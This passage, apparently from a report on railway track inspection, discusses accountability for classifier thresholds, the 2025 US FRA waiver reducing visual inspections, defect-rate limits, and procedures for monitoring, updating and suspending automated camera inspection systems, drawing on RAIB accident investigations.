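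The narrow margin proves little by itself, because some items will score just below any threshold. It would be more useful to know how much extra checking a lower threshold would have required. Suppose 6,000 sound items a year score between 0.75 and 0.80. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take about 33 hours, which would be worth it to find even one cracked rail. An engineer who had approved 0.80 without asking for that figure would find it hard to defend the decision.

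Responsibility depends on what the investigators find about the earlier tasks in the table. The reviewer is not responsible, because the crack never reached the queue. Nobody made a poor repair decision either, because nobody knew a decision was needed.

| Finding | Who answers, and for what |
|---|---|
| The engineer had approved the 0.80 threshold, the software performed as expected, and this was one of the five misses | The responsible engineer, for accepting that rate; the duty holder, for the inspection that was meant to find the remaining cracks |
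| The supplier retrained the model in February without notice, and the old version scores the crack at 0.86 | The supplier, for breaking the contract; the duty holder too, if its own log showed the change and nobody read it |
| The engineer had approved a threshold of 0.70, and a manager raised it to 0.80 to clear a backlog | The duty holder, for allowing the change without the engineer's approval |
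| The supplier knew that low sun reduced the scores of cracks | The supplier, for not warning the railway |
| The rail was badly worn, and the approval covered only rails in good condition | The duty holder, for using the software outside its scope |

In Britain the railway's legal duty applies whichever finding is correct. If ORR prosecuted, the company would have to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. It would have little evidence for this without a record of the alternatives and their costs. Engineers may prefer not to write one, because they worry that a document accepting five misses in 100 would look terrible in court.

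In the EU, a passenger could claim against the supplier under the new directive if the software was faulty. The software could still count as faulty even if it missed no more cracks than the supplier had predicted, because the test is how safe people are entitled to expect it to be. If the railway was also at fault, the supplier would still owe the passenger full compensation, though it might recover part of it from the railway.

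### Whether a signature only moves the blame

The engineer in this case relied on the supplier's figures and never saw the crack. Somebody else probably decided how many reviewers the railway could afford. Yet the engineer's signature would be one of the first things an investigator found. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

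The objection is especially convincing when a single sign-off covers everything. An engineer who signs "track inspected and safe for traffic" after each run vouches for thousands of cleared items that nobody has looked at. The signature doesn't make the track safer, and it may discourage investigators from asking who set staffing levels or tested the model.

The usual reply is that a railway needs one named person who can decide. When a reviewer finds a broken rail and a train is ten minutes away, there is no time for the supplier, the reviewers and their managers to agree. Sharing responsibility can also mean nobody acts. Staff at Audenshaw knew about the broken screws for years, but nobody followed up.

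There is good reason to give one person the decision, but it doesn't follow that the same person should answer for every earlier choice. The US rules on qualified people handle this fairly well. A qualified person must have experience, show that they understand the standards and hold written authority to order a remedy. FRA can fine individuals only for wilful violations, not for honest mistakes. But the rules don't require whoever sets a classifier's threshold to know how to test a classifier.

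A railway can apply the same principle to thresholds and updates by having each party sign only for what it controls. The supplier signs for the test results, a director signs for the number of reviewers, and the engineer signs for accepting a particular version at a particular threshold on that evidence. The engineer must also be able to refuse, which is realistic only if the railway has kept enough inspectors to do the work without that version. A director who overrules the refusal should sign in the engineer's place.

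## Reducing human inspection under conditions: the US waiver

In December 2025 the US government let railroads halve the minimum frequency of visual track inspection on lines that they also measure every month with a track geometry measurement system (TGMS). A TGMS checks measurements against fixed limits and need not use a learned classifier, so the waiver provides little evidence about how well AI recognises defects. However, it is the most detailed public example of a regulator attaching conditions to a cut in human inspection, and most of those conditions would also suit a camera system.

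### Seven years of tests and lawsuits

US rules require inspectors to examine most main lines twice a week. Railroads can run geometry cars as often as they like, but they need FRA's permission to inspect less often by eye. In 2018 FRA approved test programmes in which the largest freight railroads tried different combinations of geometry-car and visual inspections. BNSF's programme covered 1,348 miles in rural Nebraska and Wyoming (Stephens, 2024, *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*). Visual inspections there ranged from twice a month to three times a week.

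The track inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), sued and lost. In *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division v. Department of Transportation* (2019), the D.C. Circuit accepted FRA's explanation that it couldn't test a new mixture of inspections while the old ones continued. The court also accepted FRA's answer to the union's safety concerns, which was that the defects the inspectors worried about generally changed the track geometry, and that the remaining visual inspections would find any others before they became dangerous.

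FRA's first argument is only partly right. If inspectors had kept to two visits a week, BNSF could have counted what they found on the second visit and judged how serious it was. But it couldn't have learned whether inspectors with fewer routine visits do better work at trouble spots, which was part of its plan. The second argument was a prediction that the tests were needed to check.

In 2020 BNSF told FRA that its inspectors had found 4,796 geometry defects over 39.2 million miles, while its geometry cars had found 64,657 over 97% fewer miles. Per mile, the cars found about 450 times as many. BNSF later reported that the rate of geometry defects on its Chicago–Los Angeles route was 63% lower in three months of 2021 than in 2020.

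In its letter granting the waiver, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) says it concluded in 2023 that the programmes had demonstrated "potential safety benefits" from unstaffed geometry systems. However, several railroads never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their tests couldn't show the effect of doing so. A working group of FRA's advisory committee, whose members include railroads, unions and suppliers, met 11 times to try to agree on a rule but gave up, and FRA closed the task in March 2024.

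FRA let BNSF extend reduced inspection to 4,635 miles of the Chicago–Los Angeles route in 2021, but refused in 2022 to add another 4,717 miles while the committee was still at work. BNSF went to court, and in June 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court ordered FRA to allow the expansion. The main reasons, quoted in Vantuono's *‘Arbitrary and Capricious’*, were that FRA had required BNSF to show that the waiver would improve safety, whereas the law requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety".

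According to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology, the judges also wrote that BNSF had made "evidence-based claims" that automated inspection was safer than visual inspection alone. That is not a finding that weekly visits are as safe as twice-weekly ones, because the court was ruling on FRA's reasons for refusing and did not test the track itself.

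### What the railroads asked for and what they got

On 24 April 2025 the railroads' trade body, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), asked for a national waiver. FRA received 34 comments, declined to hold a hearing and granted part of the request on 5 December.

| Subject | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection, normally twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
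| Inspector's passage along each track, normally every two weeks | Once a month | No change |
| TGMS runs | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to deal with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to deal with a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to normal inspection if there are too many defects | After two months over the limit | From the next inspection week |

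FRA chose weekly inspection because it was the most common frequency in the test programmes. Three commuter railroads had also inspected weekly under older waivers, the first dating from 1974, with a staffed geometry car run every three months. FRA will consider further cuts to inspections after the first year's results. The waiver lasts five years, and FRA can pause it for any railroad, even one that has met every condition.

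The proposed 72-hour deadline had drawn some of the strongest objections. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Letter to FRA on ATI Waiver* (2025), senators pointed out that passenger trains and trains carrying hazardous materials could run over a known fault for three days. FRA said that BNSF had met the shorter deadlines without trouble and that nobody had justified longer ones.

Officials were less frank about the main change, which is that railroads may halve the number of visual inspection visits. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes the technology as a complement to visual inspection and does not mention the reduction.

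### How the conditions preserve judgement

Every reading beyond a limit counts as a defect unless a qualified person reviews the data and finds an error, such as a spike in the gauge measurement at a frog. If the reviewer is unsure, the reading still counts as a defect. A railway could apply the same rule to camera findings if false alarms were rare.

Someone must then verify every defect on site and report the measurements. At CSX, inspectors couldn't find 33% of the defects the machines had reported, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). Some were presumably false alarms, but rails that spread under a train may also be back within limits when an inspector arrives with a hand gauge. FRA's wording allows a railroad to discard a finding because of an error in the TGMS data, but doesn't list failure to find the defect on site as a reason.

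The 24-hour deadline is weaker than it looks because it starts when the qualified person validates the data, which may be days after the sensor records it. If a TGMS records wide gauge on Monday and the qualified person validates it on Thursday, the railroad has until Friday to repair the track or slow the trains. If the defect is severe, the railroad must act immediately, but only after the validation on Thursday. FRA requires prompt review "without unreasonable delay" but sets no number of hours. Its 2024 proposed rule would have required action within an hour of the vehicle passing over the defect.

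A slow review could also be hard for outsiders to spot. The monthly reports must give the date of each run, but the list of required entries doesn't include the time of validation.

The reviewer's employer has an interest in the result, since too many confirmed defects would end the reduced inspections. FRA can demand the underlying data and run its own measurement cars over the same track to compare the findings. It doesn't require an independent reviewer to re-examine a sample of the rejected findings, a safeguard that would take little work.

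Before the waiver takes effect on a line, the railroad must train its inspectors and supervisors in the new procedures. Inspectors can still make extra visits on their own initiative, and the monthly report must list these separately. Their judgement matters most at crossovers and diverging routes, which the monthly TGMS runs are not required to cover. The derailment at Hopetown Junction happened on a crossover that no measurement train had covered.

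### Working out the limits

FRA defines a TGMS defect as a geometry fault that would require the railroad to lower the track's speed class by at least one. A severe defect, which FRA calls a "multiclass drop", would require a drop of two or more. The rate for each is

defects per 100 miles = number of defects ÷ miles tested × 100

The limits are 2.0 for all TGMS defects and 0.1 for severe ones. Suppose a railroad tests 400 miles.

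| Result (invented figures) | All defects per 100 miles | Severe defects per 100 miles | Reduced inspection continues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 defects, none severe | 1.75 | 0 | Yes |
| 9 defects, none severe | 2.25 | 0 | No |
| 1 defect, and it is severe | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |

Eight ordinary defects would be exactly at the limit, which FRA allows. A single severe defect is allowed only if the railroad has tested at least 1,000 miles, because one defect in 1,000 miles equals the maximum rate of 0.1 per 100 miles.

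The result therefore depends on how the railroad groups its lines. In another invented example, line A has 400 miles and one severe defect, and line B has 800 miles and none. If the lines are separate groups, inspectors go back to visiting line A twice a week and continue to visit line B once a week. If they are one group, the rate is one severe defect in 1,200 miles, or 0.083 per 100 miles, and inspectors continue to visit line A once a week.

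Large groups are also risky, because a railroad that exceeds a limit loses the reduced inspections on every line in the group. Each railroad proposes its own groups and can change them only once a year. FRA asks railroads to consider traffic, tonnage and operating conditions when choosing groups, but it sets no maximum size.

CSX put all its waiver lines in one group. BMWED reports that in April 2026, before the waiver applied there, CSX's machines tested 26,730 miles and found 60 geometry defects and one severe defect. The limits would have allowed 534 defects over that distance, 26 of them severe.

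The distance is almost six times the length of CSX's waiver lines, which suggests the machines covered them repeatedly. Every run adds miles to the calculation, but a defect the railroad repairs after the first run doesn't appear again. A railroad can therefore lower its rate by testing more often, even if new defects develop just as quickly. More testing is welcome, but an engineer checking whether the track is improving should also look at new defects per mile of track.

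It is also unclear how much testing each calculation covers. Railroads must calculate both rates by the Saturday after a TGMS run, while FRA checks monthly averages. If the Saturday figure covers only one week's runs, a railroad that tested 400 miles that week would fail with one severe defect, even if it had tested thousands that month.

FRA did anticipate one way of manipulating the rates. A railroad could impose a speed restriction just before the run, so that the looser limits for slow track applied, and lift it afterwards without doing any maintenance. The letter prohibits this. FRA encourages restricting speed early if the restriction stays in place until the track is repaired.

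### The railroads' case

A TGMS finds small geometry faults that people can't see. In *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, Leffler quotes an AAR spokesman who said that automated inspection had cut geometry defects by 90% in some cases. Railroads also argue that fewer routine visits would expose fewer inspectors to injury and let them spend more time on switches and other trouble spots, or on repairs.

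The evidence on geometry is strong. The other claims are plausible but largely untested, and FRA treats them that way. It invited each railroad to collect data on three supposed benefits: earlier detection and repair, fewer injuries to inspectors, and better efficiency. The injury data must be connected to track inspection, so a fall in injuries among train crews wouldn't count. CSX declined to collect any of this data, so the AAR's claims lack that support on CSX's lines.

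### The unions' case

The unions want railroads to use geometry cars more, in addition to two visual inspections a week. *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025) quotes a safety director at the rail union SMART-TD, who said nothing had prevented railroads from expanding automated inspection already. That is correct, so the case for the waiver has to be based on the benefits of fewer visual inspections rather than more measurement.

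Inspectors look for many problems that hardly affect track geometry until late, if at all. BMWED's list includes blocked drains, washouts, vegetation, cracked joint bars, loose fastenings and faults in switches. The senators added that, after an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in 2021, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, had warned against relying too heavily on automated inspection.

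The union's best-known statistic is less reliable. BMWED states that automated inspection can detect only 26% of all track defects and that only a person can detect the other 74%. Elsewhere it says the machines aren't designed to detect 74% of the defects that inspectors find. The second version excludes defects that only the machines found. If inspectors found 100 defects, 74 of them undetectable by TGMS, and the machines found another 100 that the inspectors missed, people would be essential for 74 defects out of 200, or 37%.

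BMWED has better evidence in the figures that BNSF submitted before it reduced inspections. Inspectors had found 7,142 defects, of which only 156 concerned geometry. At least 42 of those 156 were severe, whereas the automated systems had found ten severe defects. The machines should be best at finding severe geometry faults. Inspectors probably found more of them because they came more often and also checked track that the machines hadn't crossed, which is an argument for keeping the visits.

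### Why fewer geometry defects are not enough

A fall in geometry defects shows that track geometry has improved, but it cannot establish that fewer visual inspections are safe. A railroad that measures geometry more often and repairs the defects it finds should see the same fall even if inspectors still visited twice a week.

The cost of fewer visits is that other defects wait longer. If inspectors visit at regular intervals and miss a certain share of defects each time, independently of earlier visits, the average wait from the appearance of a defect to its discovery is

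average wait = interval × (½ + share missed ÷ (1 − share missed))

If inspectors miss a cracked joint bar on half of their visits, they take an average of about 5 days to find it with two visits a week, 10.5 days with one and 23 days with two visits a month. Halving the number of visits doubles the wait in this model, and monthly geometry runs don't shorten it if the crack doesn't move the rails. Whether another five days matters depends on how quickly such cracks grow, which the defect limits don't measure.

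Derailments are the obvious alternative measure, but they are rare. In a hypothetical case, the waiver lines average 20 derailments a year from track faults, and reduced inspection raises that average to 25. FRA would struggle to notice the increase, because even at the old average, about one year in six would have 25 or more derailments by chance.

A better test would compare similar lines that all have monthly TGMS runs, with inspectors visiting half of them once a week and the rest twice. The Fifth Circuit described much the same comparison when it ruled for BNSF. FRA's conditions instead require an annual comparison of each railroad's track before and after the waiver began, which can't separate the effects of more measurement from those of fewer visits. FRA could still get closer to an answer by counting the dangerous non-geometry defects that inspectors find each week and checking how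 long each had probably been there.

### The roll-out in 2026

| Railroad | Start of reduced inspection | Track covered | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | 29 March | About 2,198 miles | 10 |
| BNSF | 5 April in the south, with the north due on 5 July | About 23,933 miles | 2 |
| CSX | 1 July | About 4,516 miles | 1 |

BMWED estimated that nearly a third of the largest railroads' track would be under the waiver from July. Norfolk Southern joined in August.

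Railroads must send FRA monthly reports on defects, inspections, missed runs and derailments, which FRA committed to publish with its own analysis. According to BMWED's summary of the first month, people found 2,560 defects and machines found 157 on BNSF's southern lines, while on Union Pacific's, people found about 610 and machines about 90.

Inspectors look for far more kinds of defect than a TGMS does, so they were bound to find more. The union treats their higher total as evidence that they perform better, but the totals don't show how many of the defects would have become dangerous before the next visit. The union also mentions defects that inspectors found after a TGMS had passed over the track. The TGMS may have missed these defects, they may have developed later, or they may be of a kind that it can't measure. Only the individual records could show which explanation applies to each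 defect.

To stay within the limit of 2.0 defects per 100 miles with 90 machine-found defects, Union Pacific would have had to test at least 4,500 miles that month. It had about 2,198 miles under the waiver, so unless it tested those lines more than twice, at least one of its ten groups should have returned to two visits a week. The union's count may include findings that FRA's rate leaves out, so this doesn't prove a breach. FRA should be able to settle the question from the monthly reports.

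BMWED also complains that Union Pacific and BNSF withheld the full geometry measurements that the waiver requires. In its letter, FRA asks for "all TGMS inspection records", which may or may not include the raw readings. The union's complaint about coverage is stronger. It says that none of Union Pacific's groups had complete TGMS coverage in the month before the waiver began, which would make later comparisons with that month unreliable.

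The railroads' figures may not be comparable with each other either. Before the waiver, inspectors at BNSF and Union Pacific reported about 30 defects per 100 miles of track, while those at CSX reported fewer than six. CSX may have better track, but its inspectors may also leave more minor defects unrecorded.

### Derailments near Altoona

Norfolk Southern's main line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August 2026. Nine days later, about a dozen cars derailed at nearby Horseshoe Curve, injuring no one, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Off the rails* (2026). Another train derailed near Altoona on 23 October.

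The waiver does not explain the derailments near Altoona, because the railroad had not used it there. In the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), the company says that it had kept all its visual inspections in the region and was running automated ones as well. Two of the year's four derailments near Altoona had also happened before August. A fifth followed on 1 December, the 20th in the county since 2014, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026). No cause for any of the three derailments since August appears to be public.

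FRA's letter makes clear that a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections can't use the results to show that fewer would be safe. FRA could still compare lines like this one with lines where inspectors come once a week, if it can find some with similar curves, gradients and traffic.

### The attempt to fix the frequency in law

In May 2026 Dina Titus, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, proposed a clause that would have overridden the waiver. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would require two visual inspections a week on main lines of speed class 3 or above. It would also stop the government from waiving a safety rule unless the alternative method detected every condition that FRA's rules treat as unsafe.

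No single method could pass that test. Visual inspection would fail it because inspectors can't see cracks inside a rail. The clause would therefore rule out replacing almost any method with another, however good the evidence. It would also require only four TGMS runs a year on busy class 4 track, compared with at least 12 under the waiver, although railroads could choose to do more.

The House transportation committee adopted the clause on 21 May by 35 votes to 31, with four Republicans joining 31 Democrats, according to BMWED (2026). Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, had defended automated inspection in the same debate because it finds faults "invisible to the naked eye". The committee then approved the whole transport bill by 62 votes to 2 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026).

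By 6 November the full House had neither debated nor voted on the bill, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress in January. Rick Larsen, who is expected to chair the committee then, wants to begin the next negotiations from the same bill. Larsen and Titus had jointly opposed the railroads' request in 2025, so the clause may well return.

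## Monitoring the system, changing it and returning to manual inspection

An engineer accepts an inspection system on evidence about particular cameras, one software version and the track as it was during the tests. All three change in service. Performance drift is a gradual fall in how well a system detects defects as conditions diverge from those in the tests. Nobody normally checks the items the system has cleared, so recall can fall for months before anyone notices.

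No railway appears to have published several years of recall figures for an inspection classifier in service, or described how it tested a retrained model and then accepted or rejected it. Most documented failures involve measurement trains, sensors and record-keeping, which camera systems also depend on.

### What changes after acceptance

| Change | What the data may show | What may stay hidden |
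|---|---|---|
| Dirt on a lens | A smear at the same place in every picture | Lost detail in fine cracks |
| Season | More candidates with leaves, snow or low sun | Defects under the leaves or snow |
| Repaired camera | The rail appears in a different part of the picture | A small calibration error throughout the run |
| Different speed | Gaps or stretched pictures | Slight blur |
| New component | A burst of candidates, if it resembles a defect | Its faults, if the software scores every example as sound |
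| Retrained model | Different scores for the same picture | Newly missed defects of a kind absent from the tests |
| More traffic | Nothing | Faster wear |

The railway usually knows about new components and extra traffic in advance, so its planners can warn the inspection team. Informal changes are harder to catch. From around 2018, track staff fitted two extra clips to each baseplate on the bridge at Audenshaw, according to RAIB's *Report 10/2025 Audenshaw* (2025). No Network Rail standard documented the practice. RAIB calculated that the extra clips put more load on the screws and shortened their life. A camera can photograph the clips, but the pictures don't show this effect.

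### Sheffield: 19 planned runs, five useful ones

On 11 November 2020 a freight train derailed at Sheffield station because fatigue had broken the screws holding the rails in place. Most measurement trains can't record gauge at low speed and take only one route through a station, so Network Rail scheduled a special vehicle to visit every three months. RAIB's *Report 07/2021 Sheffield* (2021) tallied the outcomes of 19 planned runs.

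| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Usable data for the line | 5 |
| Vehicle out of service | 7 |
| No driver | 2 |
| Data corrupt or impossible to locate | 3 |
| Vehicle took another line | 2 |

An alarm for cancelled runs would have caught nine of the 14 failures. Somebody would have had to check that usable data had arrived for that line to catch the other five. Nobody had measured the gauge there under a train's weight for 15 months, which RAIB considered a probable factor in the derailment.

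Planned coverage could also have distorted the risk assessment. On Network Rail's scoring sheet, the points where the train derailed would have scored 12, including three for having no measurement under load. A score of ten called for extra precautions. The depot hadn't used the sheet, but a depot that counted the scheduled visits as measurements would have scored the points at nine and taken no extra precautions.

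Staff also measured the unloaded track once a year with a trolley. The 2020 readings were about 3 mm wider than the 2019 readings along the whole 300 metres, apparently because of a calibration difference that could only be found by comparing the two runs. At the derailment site the reading had grown by 13 mm, so the track there had probably widened by about 10 mm. To see this, the engineer would have had to line up two recordings made in opposite directions, with no tool for doing so. RAIB recommended changing the data formats and analysis tools so that staff could routinely follow such trends.

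For a camera system, the equivalent precaution is to photograph the same stretch of reference track before and after every repair and compare the scores.

### Checks on the running system

Simple software can measure the sharpness and brightness of each picture before the classifier processes it. Averaging several thousand pictures from one camera reveals dirt, because the details of the track blur together while a smear stays in place. Counting individual items is the best way to measure coverage. If the software locates 5,400 of the 6,000 clips on a kilometre of track, the railway should record the other 600 as not inspected.

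Candidate rates can expose larger faults if the railway separates them by line, camera and asset type. If the left-hand and right-hand cameras normally produce similar numbers of clip candidates and the left-hand count suddenly halves, someone should check the left-hand lens. The rates are a poor guide to recall, though, when most candidates are false alarms. In a run that normally produces 200 candidates, two of them real, the count would fall only to 198 if the software stopped finding real defects altogether.

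The railway can also test the classifier by feeding it stored pictures of known defects, tagged so that no maintenance team goes out to repair them. A frozen model should score the same picture the same way every time, so an unexplained difference suggests that somebody has changed the software or its settings. But this test bypasses the camera, so it would miss a dirty lens. A depot siding with a few rail clips deliberately left out would test the camera as well, although only at low speed.

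Independent patrols can find faults that the software has no class for. They work best if the patrollers don't know the software's results and don't always walk the same route. Five weeks before the Sheffield derailment, a patroller who didn't usually work there noted marks of a moving baseplate somewhere in the points involved. RAIB thought a patroller unfamiliar with the site was perhaps more likely to record minor defects that the regular staff had stopped writing down.

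Visual patrols will miss hidden faults, so some checks need tools. After the Audenshaw derailment, Network Rail ordered hands-on inspections of similar curved track on hardwood timbers. By the end of February 2025, staff had inspected 198 sites and found loose or broken screws at 12, including one where 40 of 360 screws were defective (RAIB).

Whenever a part fails, or someone finds a defect by other means, an engineer should go back to the stored images.

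| What the engineer finds | What to investigate |
|---|---|
| No usable picture | Coverage and image-quality alarms |
| A picture with no visible defect | The inspection interval, the camera's view or the need for another method |
| A visible defect of a kind the software doesn't look for | The scope statement |
| A visible defect that the software cleared | The threshold and the model |
| A candidate that a reviewer rejected | The review |

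Tracing failures back is inexpensive and informative, but it is only possible after something has gone wrong. RAIB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) warns that an absence of serious accidents is "not necessarily an indication of safety".

A lack of alarms can mislead too. On 3 November 2025 a passenger train hit a landslip at Shap in Cumbria and derailed. The following month, according to the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing's notice *RAIB issues remote monitoring sensor warning*, RAIB issued urgent advice that lineside equipment for monitoring slopes might not detect some failures, particularly in extreme weather. A track classifier is a different kind of system, but an engineer could make the same mistake with either by assuming that no alarm means there is no fault.

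### How little a random sample can show

In an invented example, a railway checks a random 3,000 of one million cleared images and finds no defects. If D defects remain among the million and people check a share f of the images, the chance of finding none is about

(1 − f)ᴰ

With f at 0.003, this chance is 5% when D is about 1,000. At 95% confidence, the clean sample therefore shows only that no more than about 1,000 defects remain. To lower that limit to ten, people would have to check about 259,000 images. At 20 seconds each, that would take more than 1,400 hours, compared with 17 hours for the original 3,000.

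The calculation also assumes that the person checking recognises every defect. If that person misses one in five, the limit rises to about 1,250.

Random samples are just as poor at detecting drift. Suppose a fault in the system raises the number of missed defects from five per million images to 50. The chance that a sample of 3,000 images contains at least one of them rises from 1.5% to 14%, so the check would still find nothing about six times out of seven. Combining 12 monthly samples with no missed defects lowers the limit to about 83 missed defects per million images, but that figure is an average over a year in which the cameras, software and weather may all have changed.

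Targeted samples find more missed defects than random ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and 3,000 of the cleared images score between 0.60 and 0.80. If these contain 40 of the 50 missed defects, checking them all could find all 40, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain 0.15 on average. Targeted samples can also give early warning of problems such as a dirty lens, which may lower the scores of defects from 0.85 to 0.75, where the person checking will see them.

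The other ten defects score below 0.60, so this sample will never include them. They might involve a new type of clip that the software always scores as sound. Adelard advises against relying on a model's confidence values in operation, because there is little evidence of how they relate to the chance that the model is right. Inspectors can use the score to decide where to look first, but a low score does not justify leaving a location unchecked.

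A sensible plan would include a random sample of low-scoring images, with extra checks on new components and on the first runs after a camera repair or snowfall. Even these checks would miss any defect that the images don't show.

### Updating the model

Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could justify the safety of a model that keeps learning in service. The alternative is to run a frozen version and replace it deliberately.

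The effects of retraining are hard to predict because even the order of the training data can significantly change the resulting model. Adelard therefore expects any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation. A new camera may require it too, even if the model is unchanged, because the old test pictures may no longer represent what the software receives. Walter and Hegemann include change management in their requirements for DB's ARGO robot, but DB hasn't published the detailed version. A railway could use the following procedure.

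1. The supplier delivers a numbered, frozen version, with a record of its training data and settings.
2. The supplier explains in writing why the change is needed and which defect types it should affect.
3. The railway repeats the original tests on the old and new versions, at the thresholds it would use.
4. It tests both versions on new cases, including every miss it has traced back since the last update and some images that the supplier has never seen.
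5. An engineer examines each defect that the old version found and the new one misses.
6. The railway decides afresh whether the change is significant under the Common Safety Method.
7. The responsible engineer accepts or refuses the version on behalf of the duty holder.
8. The railway keeps the old version ready to use, and runs both on the same images for the first few weeks.

Step 4 uses unseen images because a supplier that adjusts its model to the same test every year can improve its test result without finding more defects on the track.

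Step 5 matters because total recall can rise even as the system gets worse at finding dangerous defects, as can happen in a shadow trial. If the new version finds eight more missing clips but misses four cracked rails that the old one found, the engineer should refuse the update.

For step 6, the railway should compare the new version with both its predecessor and the version in the original safety argument, so that the railway can detect small losses in recall that add up over successive versions.

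If the railway changes the cameras and the model together and later needs to go back to the old model, that model may not work on the new images. The engineer also couldn't tell which change had caused a fall in performance. The railway should make one change at a time unless there is an urgent reason to combine them.

### Suspending the system

Suspending the system should take less authority than restarting it. The local track engineer, the head of the review team and the engineer on call should each be able to suspend it for a line, a camera or a defect type, without needing approval from the supplier or the manager who pays for patrols. Only the responsible engineer should restart it, after finding the cause of the problem and seeing a successful test.

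| Trigger (invented figures) | Action |
|---|---|
| More than 2% of the clips on a section are missing from the data or unreadable | Treat the section as not inspected |
| 28 days have passed since the last valid run | Patrol the section |
| One camera's candidate rate halves | Check the camera and treat its last run as doubtful |
| The score of a planted picture changes without an approved update | Suspend the software on every line |
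| The software clears a visible defect that could derail a train | Suspend it for that defect type on similar track |

These triggers depend on how well the inspection system is working. The US waiver instead limits how many geometry defects the track can have before twice-weekly visual inspection resumes.

Network Rail has a standard for introducing PLPR and managing it in live use, but the standard's public summary doesn't give the conditions for suspending the system. Network Rail doesn't appear to have published an account of any suspension.

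After a suspension, the railway has to count the gap in coverage from the last valid run. Suppose a train records good pictures on 3 February and smeared ones on 3 March, and somebody notices the smear on 20 March. The track has gone 45 days without a valid inspection, and waiting for the next run on 31 March would extend an already long gap to 56 days. Inspectors need to go out at once, and if they can't, the engineer has to slow or stop the trains.

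If the software was faulty but the images were good, the railway can run the previous version on the stored images without sending anyone to the track. It should start with images from the last date a check showed the software working, which may be several runs earlier.

### Keeping enough inspectors

A fallback to manual inspection needs people who still know how to do it. Suppose a suspension affects 600 miles that need a patrol every 14 days. If a pair of patrollers can cover six miles a shift and work eight patrol shifts a fortnight, the railway needs 13 pairs. If it has kept only six pairs, they can cover 288 miles. The plan has to specify which miles they will patrol, and where trains will run slowly or not at all.

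The patrollers also need access to the track. Network Rail has moved away from using unassisted lookouts beside open lines, and more staff now work on lines closed to trains (RAIB). A fallback plan written for patrols with lookouts may no longer work, so the railway should reserve times when it can close each line. Near misses still happen under the newer arrangements, usually because staff misunderstand which line is closed. Inspectors called out in a hurry to unfamiliar track would be especially at risk.

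Inspectors can keep their skills by working on switches, joints and other track that the software doesn't cover, and by regularly and independently patrolling the track that it does cover. Network Rail's standard for basic visual inspection still recognises patrolling alongside PLPR and includes developing staff skills among its purposes, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. But Network Rail doesn't appear to have published how many patrollers it could call on if PLPR stopped.

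Local knowledge is harder to preserve than general skill. The section manager who inspected the bridge at Audenshaw in 2024 didn't know about its history of broken screws, and the track maintenance engineer had taken over in 2023 after only two weeks' overlap with the previous engineer. An inspector returning to a line after years of automated inspection would need a list of the line's past defects and repairs.

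RAIB observes that people are poorly suited to supervising an automated task when they have too little to do and then must act quickly. Monitoring staff who watch normal readings all day may respond slowly to the first real alarm, so their job should include suspension drills and other inspection work.

### Records for an investigator

Investigators at Audenshaw had good pictures and geometry data but poor records of what people had done. RAIB compared 59 geometry runs from January 2018 to August 2024 and found that the track's vertical movement over the bridge had grown from less than 5 mm to about 20 mm. But managers who no longer trusted the maintenance database had cleared out some old entries to make a "fresh start", and one engineer's inspection report was lost. Some paper records turned up in filing cabinets in a shipping container. An audit in March 2022 had still rated the maintenance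 unit "good" overall.

Recording routine readings can matter as much as recording faults. At Eastleigh, the person who measured the gauge by hand six weeks before the derailment didn't write down the figures, because the standard required a record only if something caused concern. RAIB's *Report 02/2021 Eastleigh* (2021) points out that staff were therefore less likely to notice a gradual change.

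| Investigator's question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did the system inspect this place? | Date, route, speed, location and any gaps in the recording |
| Was the defect visible? | Original image, neighbouring images and earlier runs |
| Why did the software flag or clear it? | Score, threshold, settings and a working copy of the software version |
| Why did the reviewer confirm or reject it? | Images shown, decision, reason and time taken |
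| Was the equipment working properly? | Quality alarms, planted-defect results, sample checks and camera repairs |
| Who accepted the remaining risk? | Test results, approvals, refusals and staffing decisions |
| What happened on the track? | Work orders, measurements, photographs and confirmation of the repair |

The railway should keep these records for years, since a slow change like the one at Audenshaw may not show in a few months of data. Once a year, the railway can test the records by choosing a clip at random and asking someone outside the team to use them to find out when the system last photographed it, which version scored it and who, if anyone, looked at the picture.
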